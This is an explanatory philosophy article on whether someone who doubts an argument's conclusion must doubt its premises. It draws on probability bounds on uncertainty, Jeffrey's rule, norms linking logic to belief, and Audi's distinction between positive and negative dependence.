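# Does doubting a conclusion require doubting its premises?

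## What the question asks

An argument offers one or more claims, its premises, in support of another claim, its conclusion. Someone who believes the premises and sees how they support the conclusion normally has good reason to believe the conclusion too. A further question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, is whether someone who follows an argument but doubts its conclusion has to doubt a premise as well. Philosophers disagree, partly because "doubt" and "have to" can each mean several things.

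The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) opens with a man named Ted, who is walking to work early on a freezing morning. He guesses that the temperature is below 0°C, checks the weather app on his phone out of curiosity, and sees to his astonishment that it is −30°C. He concludes that he has never been out in such cold. Written out, his argument runs:

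- It is −30°C.
- If it is −30°C, this is the lowest temperature I have ever been exposed to.
- Therefore, this is the lowest temperature I have ever been exposed to.

The app is Ted's evidence for the temperature, and his memory of earlier winters presumably supports the "if" claim. Suppose he comes to doubt the conclusion. If his mother has just told him that the family spent a winter in Yakutsk when he was two, the problem is with his beliefs about his past, and he can keep trusting the phone. If he remembers a camping trip at −25°C that felt far worse than this morning does, it is natural for him to doubt the phone. And if he merely finds it hard to believe that anything record-breaking could happen to him on the way to work, it is unclear whether he should doubt a premise or give up his doubt about the conclusion.

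### Doubt, and what falls short of it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines doubting a claim as either disbelieving it or withholding belief about it. Disbelieving a claim means believing that it is false, while withholding belief means having considered the claim and refraining from either believing or disbelieving it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* gives the same definition and stresses that nobody can withhold judgment on a question she has never considered. A stranger who has never thought about Ted's coldest day therefore has no doubts about it. A friend who has just heard the claim, has not yet settled on a view, and is open to persuasion doesn't doubt it either.

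In ordinary English, "doubt" can mean either disbelieving something or withholding judgment about it. Guilielmo (2024), in *Doubt and suspension*, separates the two with the example of a haunted house. If you doubt *that* ghosts are haunting your house, you will answer "no" when someone asks, or at least lean that way. If you have heard odd noises at night and are in doubt *whether* ghosts are haunting it, you can say neither yes nor no. Both attitudes count as doubt on the encyclopedias' definition, but they commit a person to different things. If Ted disbelieves his conclusion and sees that his premises guarantee it, he has in effect taken the view that one of them is false. If he withholds judgment, he has only left open that one of them is false.

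Confidence also comes in degrees, which philosophers measure by credence, a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Doubt seems to come in degrees too. Mellor, in *Credence*, concludes that doubt is a family of attitudes ranging from near-belief to near-disbelief. He points out that it cannot simply be a lack of belief, because people lack belief in everything they have never thought of, or simply disbelief, because a person can doubt a claim and its negation at once. At the near-belief end, doubt is compatible with belief. Moon, in *The Nature of Doubt and a New Puzzle about Belief*, observes that Fred can believe that it will rain tomorrow and still have a little doubt that it will, though "Fred believes that it will rain and doubts that it will" sounds like a contradiction.

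Moon argues that a person can have a credence below 1 without having any doubt. A teacher who walks into her classroom on an ordinary day believes that the class clown is there, and no doubt enters her head. Yet she is not as confident as she could be, since she would not stake her life on it for some petty gain. On Moon's account, a person has doubt, roughly, when she believes that she might be wrong. The gap between a credence and 1 is better called uncertainty. A credence of 0.95 leaves an uncertainty of 0.05, and someone whose credence falls from 0.95 to 0.85 has lost confidence in a claim but may well still believe it. Where degrees matter, doubt means low credence. If any credence below 1 counted as doubt, nearly everyone would already doubt nearly every premise and conclusion, and the question would hardly be worth asking.

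### How premises support a conclusion

Justification is what makes it reasonable to believe a claim; many authors use "warrant" to mean much the same thing. A person can have justification for a belief without basing the belief on it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Merla has evidence that Joey is innocent but believes it only because a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy, gave that answer.

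An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when all its premises are true. For example, "there are exactly 25 people in the room" and "if there are exactly 25, there are fewer than 100" together guarantee that there are fewer than 100. Ted's argument is also valid. The premises of an inductive argument only make its conclusion more probable, without guaranteeing it. A hundred observations of an unsuspended pencil falling are excellent evidence that the next one will fall, but all hundred observations would still be true if the next one hovered.

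Epistemologists speak of transmission when a conclusion has justification because its premises do, as when Ted's justification for believing that it is −30°C gives him justification for believing that he has set a personal record. Transmission is easy to confuse with closure, the principle that whoever has justification for some premises, and knows that they entail a conclusion, has justification for the conclusion. Closure leaves open where that justification comes from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an example about pigs. If Albert is a pig and Brutus belongs to the same species, then Brutus is a pig, but unless the two are related, Brutus is not a pig *because* Albert is. Similarly, a belief can follow from justified premises without getting its justification from them. Suppose a woman sees that something is so, infers a further claim from it,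 and then deduces what she saw from that claim. She has justification for what she deduced, as closure requires, but all of it still comes from having seen it.

Even when transmission succeeds, the conclusion may have other support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a passenger on a train to Edinburgh who sees the station sign at Newcastle at 16:00. At 16:05 the ticket controller tells her that the train is not yet in Scotland, and she can infer that she is not yet in Edinburgh. If she later learns that the controller was joking, she can no longer rely on that argument, but she can keep her conclusion because the sign also supports it.

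Closure is about justification, not doubt, so it doesn't settle the question. It implies that anyone who lacks justification for the conclusion, and knows that the premises entail it, lacks justification for the premises taken together. But Ted may doubt his conclusion despite having excellent justification for it, and closure then implies nothing about his premises. Some philosophers also reject closure for arguments with many premises, because the small risks of error in the premises add up.

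### How doubt arises

A defeater is something that removes or weakens justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* illustrates the two main kinds, which owe much to the work of the philosopher John Pollock:

- A *rebutting* defeater counts against the claim itself. Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field and believes that a sheep is there; then the owner of the field comes by and tells her that there are no sheep in it.
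- An *undercutting* defeater discredits the ground for the claim and leaves its truth open. A visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, and the superintendent then explains that red lamps are shining on them to show up hairline cracks. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red is no longer a reason to think so.

Either kind of defeater can weaken a belief without destroying it. Ted would have a rebutting defeater for his premise about the temperature if a weather station down the road reported −12°C, and an undercutting one if he found the app was set to another city.

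Defeaters also differ in which part of an argument they damage. Mark believes that his computer has a hardware fault because his wife told him that Peter, an expert, thinks so. He loses a premise when he discovers that his wife heard this from John, not Peter, and that John knows little about computers. Someone else proves a theorem by flawless reasoning, but knows that her coffee contains a drug that causes serious reasoning errors. She has reason to doubt the theorem but not the axioms she started from.

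### Versions of the question

The coffee case shows that someone can doubt a conclusion without doubting any premise, by doubting the step from premises to conclusion. This is common with inductive arguments, because their premises don't guarantee their conclusions. Someone who learns that the next pencil has a steel core and hangs in a strong magnetic field can doubt that it will fall while still believing all hundred observations. The harder version of the question concerns a valid argument whose validity the doubter sees clearly and has no reason to question.

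The question could be whether someone who doubts a conclusion must doubt every premise or only some premise. The first demand is far too strong for most arguments. Someone who doubts that there are fewer than 100 people in a room may well doubt a head count of 25, but has no reason to doubt that 25 is less than 100. The weaker demand could mean that she must doubt at least one particular premise, or only that she must doubt that the premises are *all* true. A cautious person might doubt that they are all true but, considering them one at a time, find none that she is willing to give up.

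"Must" could also mean either that the doubter ought to doubt a premise or only that she has a reason to, which other reasons might outweigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes Hartry Field's norm that a person who accepts an argument as valid ought not to believe its premises without believing its conclusion. The norm forbids this combination but does not specify which attitude to change, so a person can comply by dropping the doubt. Wright (2002), in *Antisceptics Simple and Subtle*, counts an argument as cogent only if it could rationally move someone past doubt about its conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case, set during Barack Obama's presidency, of a man who has been out of touch for years and doubts that Obama is president. When he learns that both CNN and the New York Times report that Obama is president, he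 reasonably changes his mind, since his earlier doubt did not oblige him to distrust the two news organisations.

His cousin, though, does distrust them, and the argument will not persuade her until somebody addresses that distrust, whether or not she has good grounds for it. It may also matter whether a doubt is itself reasonable. Alvin Plantinga holds that an unreasonable belief can defeat a reasonable one. In his example, a man whose cognitive disorder makes him believe that his head is made of blown glass can no longer rationally believe that it is flesh and bone. William Alston replied that a belief can defeat another only if it has something in its favour. *Scepticism as Resistance to Evidence* describes James Pryor as holding a middle position, on which an unjustified doubt leaves a person's justification in place but rationally obstructs her from basing a belief on it.

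### The asymmetry and the four answers

All these versions arise from an apparent difference between the two directions. Ted's belief about his record depends positively on his belief about the temperature, meaning that the temperature belief justifies it. Without the −30°C, he has no reason to think he has set a record. His belief about the temperature comes from the phone and gets no justification from his belief about the record. At most it depends on the conclusion negatively, in the sense that doubting or refuting the conclusion would weaken a justification that came from elsewhere. The camping trip casts doubt on the temperature reading in this way, but the winter in Yakutsk doesn't, because it bears only on the claim about Ted's past. If premises depend on conclusions only negatively or not at all, then doubt about a conclusion need not threaten a premise just because doubt about a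 premise threatens the conclusion.

Philosophers have given four main answers. The first is that coherence requires someone who doubts the conclusion to doubt the premises too, because nobody who accepts an argument as valid may believe its premises and refuse to believe its conclusion. The second, which draws on Robert Audi's notion of negative dependence, is that doubt extends to the premises because a doubtful conclusion can defeat them even if they were never based on it. The third is that the requirement holds only for arguments whose premises presuppose the conclusion. Wright (2007), in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, maintains that G. E. Moore's argument from "Here is a hand" to the existence of a material world is one of these. The fourth is that a reasonable person may doubt a conclusion and still believe every premise. For example, someone may believe of each ticket in a large lottery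 that it will lose, yet doubt that they all will.

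## What logic and probability require of someone who doubts a conclusion

Suppose Ted is certain that it is −30°C, and certain that if it is −30°C, he has never been out in such cold. He also sees that these claims together guarantee that he has set a record. If he still gives the record a credence of only 0.7, he is giving a credence of 0.3 to possibilities he has already ruled out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) states the general result as a theorem: if every premise of a valid argument has probability 1, so does the conclusion. Anyone who is less than certain of the conclusion must therefore be less than certain of at least one premise, or her credences are incoherent.

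Few people are certain of their premises, though. Ted's app could be wrong, and so could his memory. For valid arguments, probability theory sets an exact limit on how confident someone can coherently be in the premises, given how much they doubt the conclusion.

### The bound on uncertainty

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, uses a story to introduce the limit on how much doubt about premises can add to doubt about a conclusion. A student, John, reads on a notice board that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture. On his way there he meets Bright hurrying the other way, infers that Dullard is lecturing, and goes to the pub instead. His friend Mary objects that the notice may be wrong and that Bright may have lied, so John's conclusion is more likely to be wrong than either of his premises. Jane, who is writing a thesis on probability, agrees, but says it can't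 be much more likely to be wrong. The uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. If John gives each premise a credence of at least 0.99, he must give the conclusion at least 0.98.

Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, proved this result, and Ernest Adams made it the foundation of a logic for uncertain premises. Write P(A) for a person's credence in a claim A, and u(A) for her uncertainty about it, which is 1 − P(A). If the premises A₁ to Aₙ together entail the conclusion C, then:

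u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ)

The proof needs only four steps.

1. Take an argument with one premise, A. Since A entails C, C is true in every possibility in which A is true, and it may be true in others as well. So P(C) is at least as high as P(A), and u(C) is no greater than u(A). "It has four sides" cannot be less probable than "it is square".
2. Two premises, A and B, amount to the single premise "A and B". By step 1, u(C) is no greater than u(A and B).
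3. "A and B" is false only if A is false or B is false. The sum u(A) + u(B) covers all of these possibilities, and it counts twice any in which both are false. So u(A and B) is no greater than u(A) + u(B).
4. For a third premise, treat "A and B" as one claim and repeat step 3. The same move works for any number of premises.

Jane demonstrates the third step with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. If both lie lengthwise in the box, they must overlap by at least 0.7. The length of each match represents the credence in one premise, and the overlap represents the credence that both are true.

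Suppose someone gives the conclusion of a valid argument a credence of 0.4. Her uncertainty about it is 0.6, so her uncertainties about the premises must add up to at least 0.6. If there is only one premise, she can give it a credence of at most 0.4, so doubting the conclusion requires at least as much doubt about the premise. If there are three premises, her uncertainty about at least one of them must be 0.2 or more, because three numbers below 0.2 add up to less than 0.6. But she can still give each of the three a credence of 0.8, and if there are ten premises, she can give each a credence of 0.94.

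Suppes also proved that credences as high as these are possible. In a simple model with three premises and five equally likely possibilities, each premise is false in just one possibility, and no two are false in the same one. Each premise then has a probability of 0.8, but all three are true together in only two of the five possibilities. A conclusion that is true in just those two has a probability of 0.4. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, state that the conclusion can be as uncertain as the bound allows whenever the argument needs all its premises.

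A person who gives a claim a credence of 0.8 is fairly confident of it and does not doubt it in any ordinary sense. So when an argument has several premises, coherence requires someone who doubts the conclusion to be less than certain of some premise, which is much weaker than doubting it. Even someone who is certain that the conclusion is false can give each of three premises a credence of two-thirds. But anyone who doubts the conclusion does have to doubt that the premises are all true. By the second step of the proof, her credence that they are all true can be no higher than her credence in the conclusion, so if she gives the conclusion 0.4, she can give the premises together at most 0.4. This bound does not determine which premises she must be less sure of. She can coherently be certain of two of three premises and give the third a credence of 0.4, or give all three 0.8.

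### When the premises have to lose more

In the model with five possibilities, no two premises are ever false together, which lets each keep as much credence as possible. If the premises are independent, the credence that all of them are true is the product of their separate credences. Three independent premises at 0.8 have a joint credence of 0.512, which is too high for someone who gives the conclusion 0.4. If she gives all three the same credence, it can be at most about 0.74. For ten independent premises, the limit is about 0.91. The requirement is strictest when the premises are either all true or all false, as they might be if Ted read all of them in one dubious almanac. The credence that all of them are true then equals the credence in each, so none can exceed 0.4. Adams and Levine do not assume independence, because they regard it as a substantive claim about the world that logic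 cannot supply.

An argument can also have more premises than its conclusion needs. Adams and Levine describe a telephone survey of 1,000 people, 629 of whom report that they are Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 of them are Democrats depends on all 1,000 answers. Someone who gives it a credence of 0.4 can still be almost sure of each answer, since a thousand tiny uncertainties easily add up to 0.6. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats is much more robust, because it would still be true if 29 of the 629 reports were wrong.

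To doubt this second conclusion, a person has to suspect many mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a refined version of the bound, proved by Adams and Levine, for arguments with redundant premises. It divides each premise's uncertainty by the size of the smallest group of premises that includes it and whose removal would just break the argument. In the survey, this group has 30 members. If the credence in "at least 600" is 0.4, the uncertainties of the 629 answers must add up to at least 30 × 0.6, or 18, so the doubter must expect at least 18 of those people to have misreported their party. Her credence in each individual answer can still be about 0.97. A premise that the argument doesn't need has no weight in the refined bound, so doubting it cannot make her credences coherent.

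One of Ted's premises is an "if" claim, and Suppes considers two ways of assigning a probability to such a claim. One is to treat "if it is −30°C, this is a record" as meaning "either it is not −30°C or this is a record". The ordinary bound then applies, and if Ted's credence in the record is 0.4, he can hold both premises at 0.7. The other is to use his conditional credence, which is his credence that this is a record on the supposition that it is −30°C. His credence in the conclusion must then be at least the product of his credences in the two premises. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, he cannot hold both at 0.7, and at least one must fall to about 0.63 or below. Adams and Levine leave conditional premises out of their study for this reason.

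All these results assume that credences obey the rules of probability, and Mary asks why they should. She accepts those rules for coins and random samples, but not for how confident someone is that Goya painted a certain picture. Edgington begins her defence by pointing out that people need degrees of confidence to act sensibly. Two people may both believe that there will be no storm at sea, but only one takes his boat out, because he is virtually certain and the other thinks it only slightly more likely than not. Edgington concedes that exact numbers idealise people's actual confidence, and warns against trusting results that depend on small numerical differences. The main pattern doesn't depend on such differences. Serious doubt about a conclusion requires serious doubt about the premise if there is only one, noticeable uncertainty about at least one premise if there are a few, and possibly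 only a trace of uncertainty about each if there are very many.

### Inductive arguments and Jeffrey's rule

The bound holds only where the premises guarantee the conclusion. In another of Edgington's examples, someone is 90% confident that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% confident that John will get a higher mark than Sue. She must then be at least 70% confident that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. Suppose instead that the three play one another at tennis, and that she is 90% confident that Mary will beat John and 80% confident that John will beat Sue. She can coherently have any credence that Mary will beat Sue, even 0, because people sometimes lose to opponents they "should" beat. If she becomes convinced that Sue will win that match, she need not change her mind about the other two.

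Doubting the conclusion of an inductive argument can still give someone a reason to doubt a premise. If a premise makes a conclusion more probable, then the conclusion also makes the premise more probable. For example, a wet lawn is evidence that it rained overnight, and rain overnight is a reason to expect a wet lawn. So a person who becomes less confident that it rained may have less reason to believe that the lawn is wet, unless she was already sure of it.

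A rule due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gives the size of the effect. Suppose a woman looks out at dawn, thinks that the lawn is wet, and infers that it rained. The light is poor, so she is certain of neither claim. Let E be the premise that the lawn is wet and C the conclusion that it rained. Her credence that the lawn is wet if it rained, P(E|C), is 0.9, and her credence that it is wet if it did not rain, P(E|not-C), is 0.3, since dew or a sprinkler could have wetted it. Her credence in rain is 0.8. Her credence in the premise then follows from the law of total probability, which Suppes also uses in his proofs:

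P(E) = P(E|C) × P(C) + P(E|not-C) × P(not-C) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78

She now reads that the nearest weather station recorded a dry night, and her credence in rain drops to 0.3. Jeffrey's rule is to keep the two conditional probabilities as they were and put in the new credence in C:

P(E) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.48

Before the report she was fairly confident that the lawn was wet. Now she thinks it slightly more likely to be dry than wet, though all she has learned about the lawn comes from what she learned about the rain. Her credence in the rain fell by 0.5, and her credence in the premise, that the lawn is wet, fell by 0.6 times as much, or 0.3. The 0.6 is the difference between the probability of a wet lawn given rain and its probability given no rain. The smaller that difference, the less her doubt about the rain lowers her credence in the premise. A valid argument with one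 premise is the special case in which P(E|not-C) is 0, because the premise cannot be true without the conclusion. The credence in the premise then falls in proportion to the credence in the conclusion.

The calculation is correct only if the conditional probabilities stay fixed while the credence in the conclusion changes. That is a reasonable assumption for the weather report, which bears on the lawn only through the rain. It would be a mistake if she came to doubt the rain because a neighbour told her that the weather had been so dry that he had run the sprinkler all night. Her credence in rain might again fall to 0.3, but the lawn would now very probably be wet whether or not it had rained. If both conditional probabilities rise to 0.95, so does her credence that the lawn is wet. She then doubts the conclusion but is more confident of the premise than before. How someone's credence in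 a premise should change therefore depends on why they doubt the conclusion, as well as on their new credence in it.

Doubting a conclusion does not lower a person's credence in a premise she is certain of. Suppose the woman has walked across the lawn in her slippers and is certain that it is wet. Her credence that it is wet is then 1 whether she supposes that it rained or that it did not. The values of 0.9 and 0.3 from before she went out no longer apply. When her credence in rain falls to 0.3, her credence that the lawn is wet is 1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7, which is still 1.

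Near-certainty about a premise protects it almost as much. If her credence in the wet lawn had been 0.99 when her credence in rain was 0.8, the same fall in her credence in rain would have left her credence in the wet lawn at 0.965 or higher, whatever the two conditional probabilities were, as long as they stayed fixed. This situation is common because the premises of inductive arguments are often things that people have seen or measured, like the hundred falling pencils.

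### From coherence to a norm

The results so far describe which credences fit together. Whether they also tell a person what to do is a separate question, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people are too quick to assume that they do. In his view, deductive logic is about relations between claims, such as whether one implies another, whereas reasoning is what people do when they form, keep or give up beliefs. So even if certain premises imply a conclusion, it doesn't yet follow that a person should infer it.

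Harman argued against the natural idea that you ought to believe whatever your beliefs imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several objections to it, most of them his. The most important one here is that a person who notices what her beliefs imply may find it incredible, and the reasonable response may then be to drop one of those beliefs. Believing every consequence would also fill her mind with clutter, such as the claim that either she is wearing blue socks or pigs can fly. Some consequences are impossible for anyone to derive, because even the shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. John Broome added that every claim implies itself, so on this principle people ought to believe whatever they already believe, however carelessly they formed the belief.

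Under the reverse rule, anyone who doubts what her beliefs imply ought to doubt one of those beliefs. This rule has a fault much like the one Broome found, although Harman's first objection may seem to favour it. It would turn any doubt, however silly, into an obligation to give something up. If Ted doubts his record only because he can't imagine anything so remarkable happening on the way to work, the rule requires him to doubt either a reliable app or a clear memory, when he could simply stop doubting the record.

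John MacFarlane calls a principle that links facts about implication to what people ought to believe a bridge principle, and he classifies the candidates by three choices:

- how strong the demand is: that a person ought to have a certain attitude, that she may have it, or only that she has some reason to have it
- whether it concerns believing the conclusion or merely not disbelieving it
- how much of the sentence the "ought", "may" or "reason" governs.

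Combining the options gives eighteen principles. The last choice, the scope of the "ought", matters most here. In "if you believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion", the "ought" has narrow scope because it applies only to the conclusion. In Hartry Field's norm against believing the premises without believing the conclusion, it has wide scope because it applies to the whole combination. A person can therefore comply with Field's norm by believing the conclusion or by giving up a premise, just as a person can comply with "Don't drink and drive" by staying sober or by taking the bus.

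In Field and Milne's *The Normative Role of Logic* (2009), Field regards the wide-scope reading as the obvious solution to Harman's first problem, since a person who finds the conclusion incredible can comply by giving up a premise. How much doubt this norm excludes depends on MacFarlane's second choice. A principle against *disbelieving* the conclusion while believing the premises rules out only the stronger kind of doubt, so Ted could satisfy it by believing both premises and withholding judgment about his record. A principle against believing the premises without also believing the conclusion rules out withholding judgment too, but it brings back the problem of clutter unless it is limited to conclusions the person has considered. Even with that limit, the principle still applies to doubt, since doubting a claim involves having considered it.

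Field prefers to state the norm in terms of credence. If n premises obviously entail a conclusion, a person's credence in the conclusion should be at least the sum of her credences in the premises, minus (n − 1). This is the uncertainty bound restated as a requirement on the believer. Suppose she gives each of three premises 0.9 and the conclusion 0.4. Her credences in the premises add up to 2.7, and subtracting 2 leaves 0.7, so her credence in the conclusion is too low. She can raise it to 0.7, lower her credence in each premise to 0.8, or change both, for instance to 0.55 for the conclusion and 0.85 for each premise. This norm is also compatible with an author believing every statement in her book but expecting a mistake somewhere, because small uncertainties about many statements can add up to a large uncertainty about the whole book.

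The norm includes the word "obviously" so that people are able to follow it. Field's example is the belief, once quite reasonable, that no continuous curve could pass through every point of a square. Mathematicians held it along with other beliefs that implied the opposite, and nobody saw the conflict until Giuseppe Peano constructed such a curve. It would be harsh to call them irrational for doubting a consequence that nobody had yet drawn. MacFarlane worries that if the norm covered only the implications people know of, then the less logic they knew, the freer they would be to believe what they please. Field's restriction avoids part of this problem, since an implication can be obvious even to someone who has failed to notice it. Field admits that what counts as obvious varies with the person being judged and the person judging. Evershed (2021), in *Another way logic might be normative*,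 argues that even with such repairs, principles based on which arguments are valid have yet to meet Harman's challenge, and that principles based on which arguments are *invalid* do better.

Even if the wide-scope norm is sound, it does not oblige anyone who doubts a conclusion to doubt a premise. When Peano published his construction of a space-filling curve, the sensible response was to stop doubting that such a curve existed. But it is usually better to doubt the assumptions when someone derives an absurdity from plausible ones. Either response satisfies the norm, so anyone who claims that a person in the second case *should* doubt a premise needs a reason besides coherence.

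Niko Kolodny goes further and denies that there is any separate requirement to be coherent. In his view, contradictory beliefs are a problem because at least one of them must go against the evidence. A person could remove the contradiction by keeping the belief that goes against the evidence, and Kolodny thinks that caring about coherence for its own sake would be a fetish for "psychic tidiness". On this view, Ted should consider what the app, his memory and his reasons for doubt support. If the app is reliable, his memory is clear and his only reason to doubt the record is a sense of strangeness, then his doubt is the attitude at fault, and he has no reason to extend it to either premise. Broome objects that Kolodny assumes the evidence never leaves a person free to choose between two opposed beliefs. If it sometimes does, each belief could be permissible on its own, and only a requirement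 of coherence would explain what is wrong with holding both.

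## Audi on negative and positive dependence

Coherence alone does not require a person to doubt a premise, but evidence against the premise might. A doubtful conclusion can supply such evidence, even if the premise was never based on the conclusion. The distinction between positive and negative dependence, which Audi (1993) develops in *The Structure of Justification*, helps explain how. Audi drew the distinction for a different purpose, to defend foundationalism, a theory of where justification comes from, against its main rival, coherentism.

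### The dispute over coherence

Foundationalism and coherentism are both attempts to explain where a chain of reasons ends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* gives the example of someone who believes that tomorrow is Wednesday because she believes that today is Tuesday and that Wednesday follows Tuesday. Her first belief is justified only if the other two are, so we can ask what justifies those. Foundationalists hold that the questions stop at basic beliefs, which are justified without support from other beliefs. Seeing a green field, for instance, may be all the justification a person needs for believing that there is one in front of her. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by fitting together, which they do when they are consistent, explain one another and make one another probable. They often compare a body of beliefs to an arch, in which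 each brick helps to hold up the others.

Beliefs can lose their justification, and this seems to favour the coherentists. Audi, in *Epistemology* (1998), imagines standing in what looks like a green field but feeling only smooth ground, and no grass, as he walks across it. His belief that he is in a field now conflicts with his other beliefs and may no longer be justified. A coherentist can argue that if incoherence takes the justification away, coherence must have been providing it. And if that is true even of a belief about what is in plain sight, there may be no basic beliefs.

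### The cabin and the well

Audi grants that incoherence can defeat the belief about the field, but denies that this shows where the belief's justification came from. Fire can destroy a wooden cabin, but it doesn't follow that the absence of fire produced the cabin. In general, we can't infer what something is based on from what could destroy or outweigh it. Two unrelated beliefs also don't conflict, but that doesn't make one a ground for the other.

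Audi then asks how incoherence can defeat justification. The smooth ground threatens his belief about the field only because he has good reason to think that the ground is smooth and that a field would feel different. Foundationalists will trace those reasons back to perception and other basic sources. In a case of undercutting, Audi sees a bird on a branch, moves six feet to his left with nothing blocking his view, and no longer sees it. He now has reason to think that he might be hallucinating, which undercuts his belief that the bird is there without showing that it isn't. This too works only because he has independent justification for thinking that seeing the bird and hallucinating it exclude each other. He concludes that coherence matters to justification only because some beliefs are justified independently of it.

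Audi's best-known illustration is a man who gets his water from a well. The man depends positively on the well and on the rain that fills it. He also depends on the people who could poison the well, but only negatively, because their restraint doesn't supply the water. Likewise, the belief about the field gets its justification from sight, although touch could defeat it. By 1983 Audi was already contrasting dependence with this kind of vulnerability and arguing that foundationalists need not treat basic beliefs as immune to defeat.

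The comparison also fits what happens after a defeat. The walker in the smooth field still sees green, just as the poisoned well is still full. McGrath points out in *Undercutting Defeat* that a person who loses justification in this way still has the original ground, but it no longer justifies the belief.

The resulting view is moderate foundationalism. On this view, basic beliefs can usually lose their justification, and inferences from them need not be deductively valid. Other beliefs may get extra support from coherence, as long as basic beliefs support them enough to keep them justified without it. Strong foundationalists accept as foundations only beliefs that nothing could defeat. In *The Role of Fallibility and Defeasibility in Moderate Foundationalism*, Audi (2018) says that he has rejected that requirement since at least the late 1970s. In the textbook, he borrows a phrase associated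 with Aristotle and describes foundations as "unmoved movers" that need not be "unmovable".

### From perception to premises and conclusions

Audi's examples are about perception. Applying his distinction to premises and conclusions is an extension of his view, though a short one, since his field example can easily be written as an argument:

- There is a grassy field all around me.
- If there is a grassy field all around me, I will feel grass as I walk.
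- Therefore, I will feel grass as I walk.

The walker has excellent reason to doubt the conclusion, because he is walking and feels no grass. He got the first premise by looking, without relying on the conclusion. He should still doubt that premise, because he can see what follows from it and is surer of the second premise.

Ted can reason the same way if he doubts his record because of the camping trip at −25°C. He knows that his two premises guarantee a record, so he has reason to doubt that both are true. If he remembers his past winters well, the premise about the temperature is more likely to be the false one.

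In Ted's case, the memory also counts against the reading directly, since it suggests that the air is warmer than −25°C. His doubt about the record might then result from this evidence against the reading and give him no further reason to doubt it. The woman who inferred overnight rain from a wet lawn is a clearer example, because the report of a dry night counted against her belief that the lawn was wet only by counting against the rain. She had judged the lawn by looking at it, so her belief that it was wet depended only negatively on whether it had rained.

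If this extension is right, a premise can be basic and still give way to doubt about what follows from it. The fact that a premise doesn't rest on a conclusion doesn't show that doubt about the conclusion cannot matter to the premise. Mattey, in *The Role of Coherence in Foundationalism*, notes that on Audi's account a person can discover error or a lack of justification at any point in a chain of beliefs. If doubting a conclusion does give someone reason to doubt a premise, it doesn't follow that the premise rested on the conclusion or that the argument was circular.

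### How strong a doubt has to be

The distinction does not determine when a doubt about a conclusion is strong enough to defeat a premise. In the field example, Audi says that his "better justified beliefs" outweigh his visual belief, so the result depends on which beliefs are better justified. If he were wearing thick boots, he might do better to trust his eyes. Ted has to weigh his memory of the camping trip against the record of a reliable app.

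In *The Structure of Defeat*, Graham and Lyons stress that further information can defeat a defeater. Suppose Ted remembers that a gale was blowing throughout the camping trip. That would explain why −25°C felt so much worse, and he could trust the phone again without rechecking it.

A reason to doubt a conclusion is not always a reason to doubt what entails it. Someone draws a card from a full pack. If it is the ace of hearts, it must be red. She then learns that it isn't a diamond. The probability that it is red falls from one half to one third, but the probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 39. The evidence has ruled out half the red cards, but the ace of hearts was not among them. However, if her credence that the card is red fell below her earlier credence that it was the ace of hearts, she would have to lower the latter too, because she can't coherently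 be more confident that the card is the ace of hearts than that it is red.

Jennifer Lackey, like Plantinga, holds that even an irrational doubt can defeat a well-supported belief. Graham and Lyons object by showing how to construct counterexamples. If wishful thinking or a brain tumour gives someone a belief that conflicts with a claim she has very strong evidence for, then on Lackey's view she should stop believing the claim, though she has no evidence against it. Audi similarly suggests that foundationalists will not let incoherence outweigh a belief's justification unless the person has independent justification for thinking the belief false or improbable. If the same is true of premises and conclusions, Ted's mere sense that nothing record-breaking could happen to him does not weaken his justification for believing the reading on his phone.

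The distinction between positive and negative dependence does not imply that every premise depends negatively on every conclusion that follows from it. In an example about adding up a column of figures, Audi rejects closure, and so allows that someone can have justification for a premise but not for something they see follows from it. Negative dependence explains how doubt about a conclusion can pass back to a premise, but that it does so must be argued in each case.

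### Is the absence of defeaters a source of justification?

A coherentist can reply that the well example assumes too much. If a belief is justified only when nothing defeats it, then the absence of defeaters is one of the conditions for its justification, and a complete account of what justifies the belief should include that absence. People may mention only the positive sources because those interest them more, just as they say a fire started because someone struck a match and don't mention the oxygen.

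Even if this reply works, it falls well short of establishing coherentism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who believes that Joan is sitting, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that tomorrow is Wednesday. These beliefs don't contradict one another, so they aren't incoherent, but they also aren't coherent, because none supports another. A rule that incoherent beliefs lack justification therefore doesn't require justified beliefs to cohere.

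Mattey reports that Audi also answers that a necessary condition for something need not be part of what constitutes it. Friction always produces heat, but the heat is not part of the friction. Coherence might accompany justified beliefs in the same way. This answers the claim that coherence is a source of justification because it is always present. It is less effective against the claim about defeaters, since having justification for a belief does not produce the absence of defeaters as friction produces heat.

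Zangwill addresses that claim in *Epistemic/Non-epistemic Dependence*, arguing that not being defeated is necessary for knowledge but isn't part of what makes something knowledge. He extends the point to justification. His example is a woman who saw Tom steal a library book and so knows that he stole it. She would not have known this if Tom had had an identical twin in the library that day, or if she had taken a hallucinogenic drug, and countless other things could have prevented her from knowing it. Zangwill finds it bizarre to say that the absence of each of these makes her belief knowledge in the way that her experience does.

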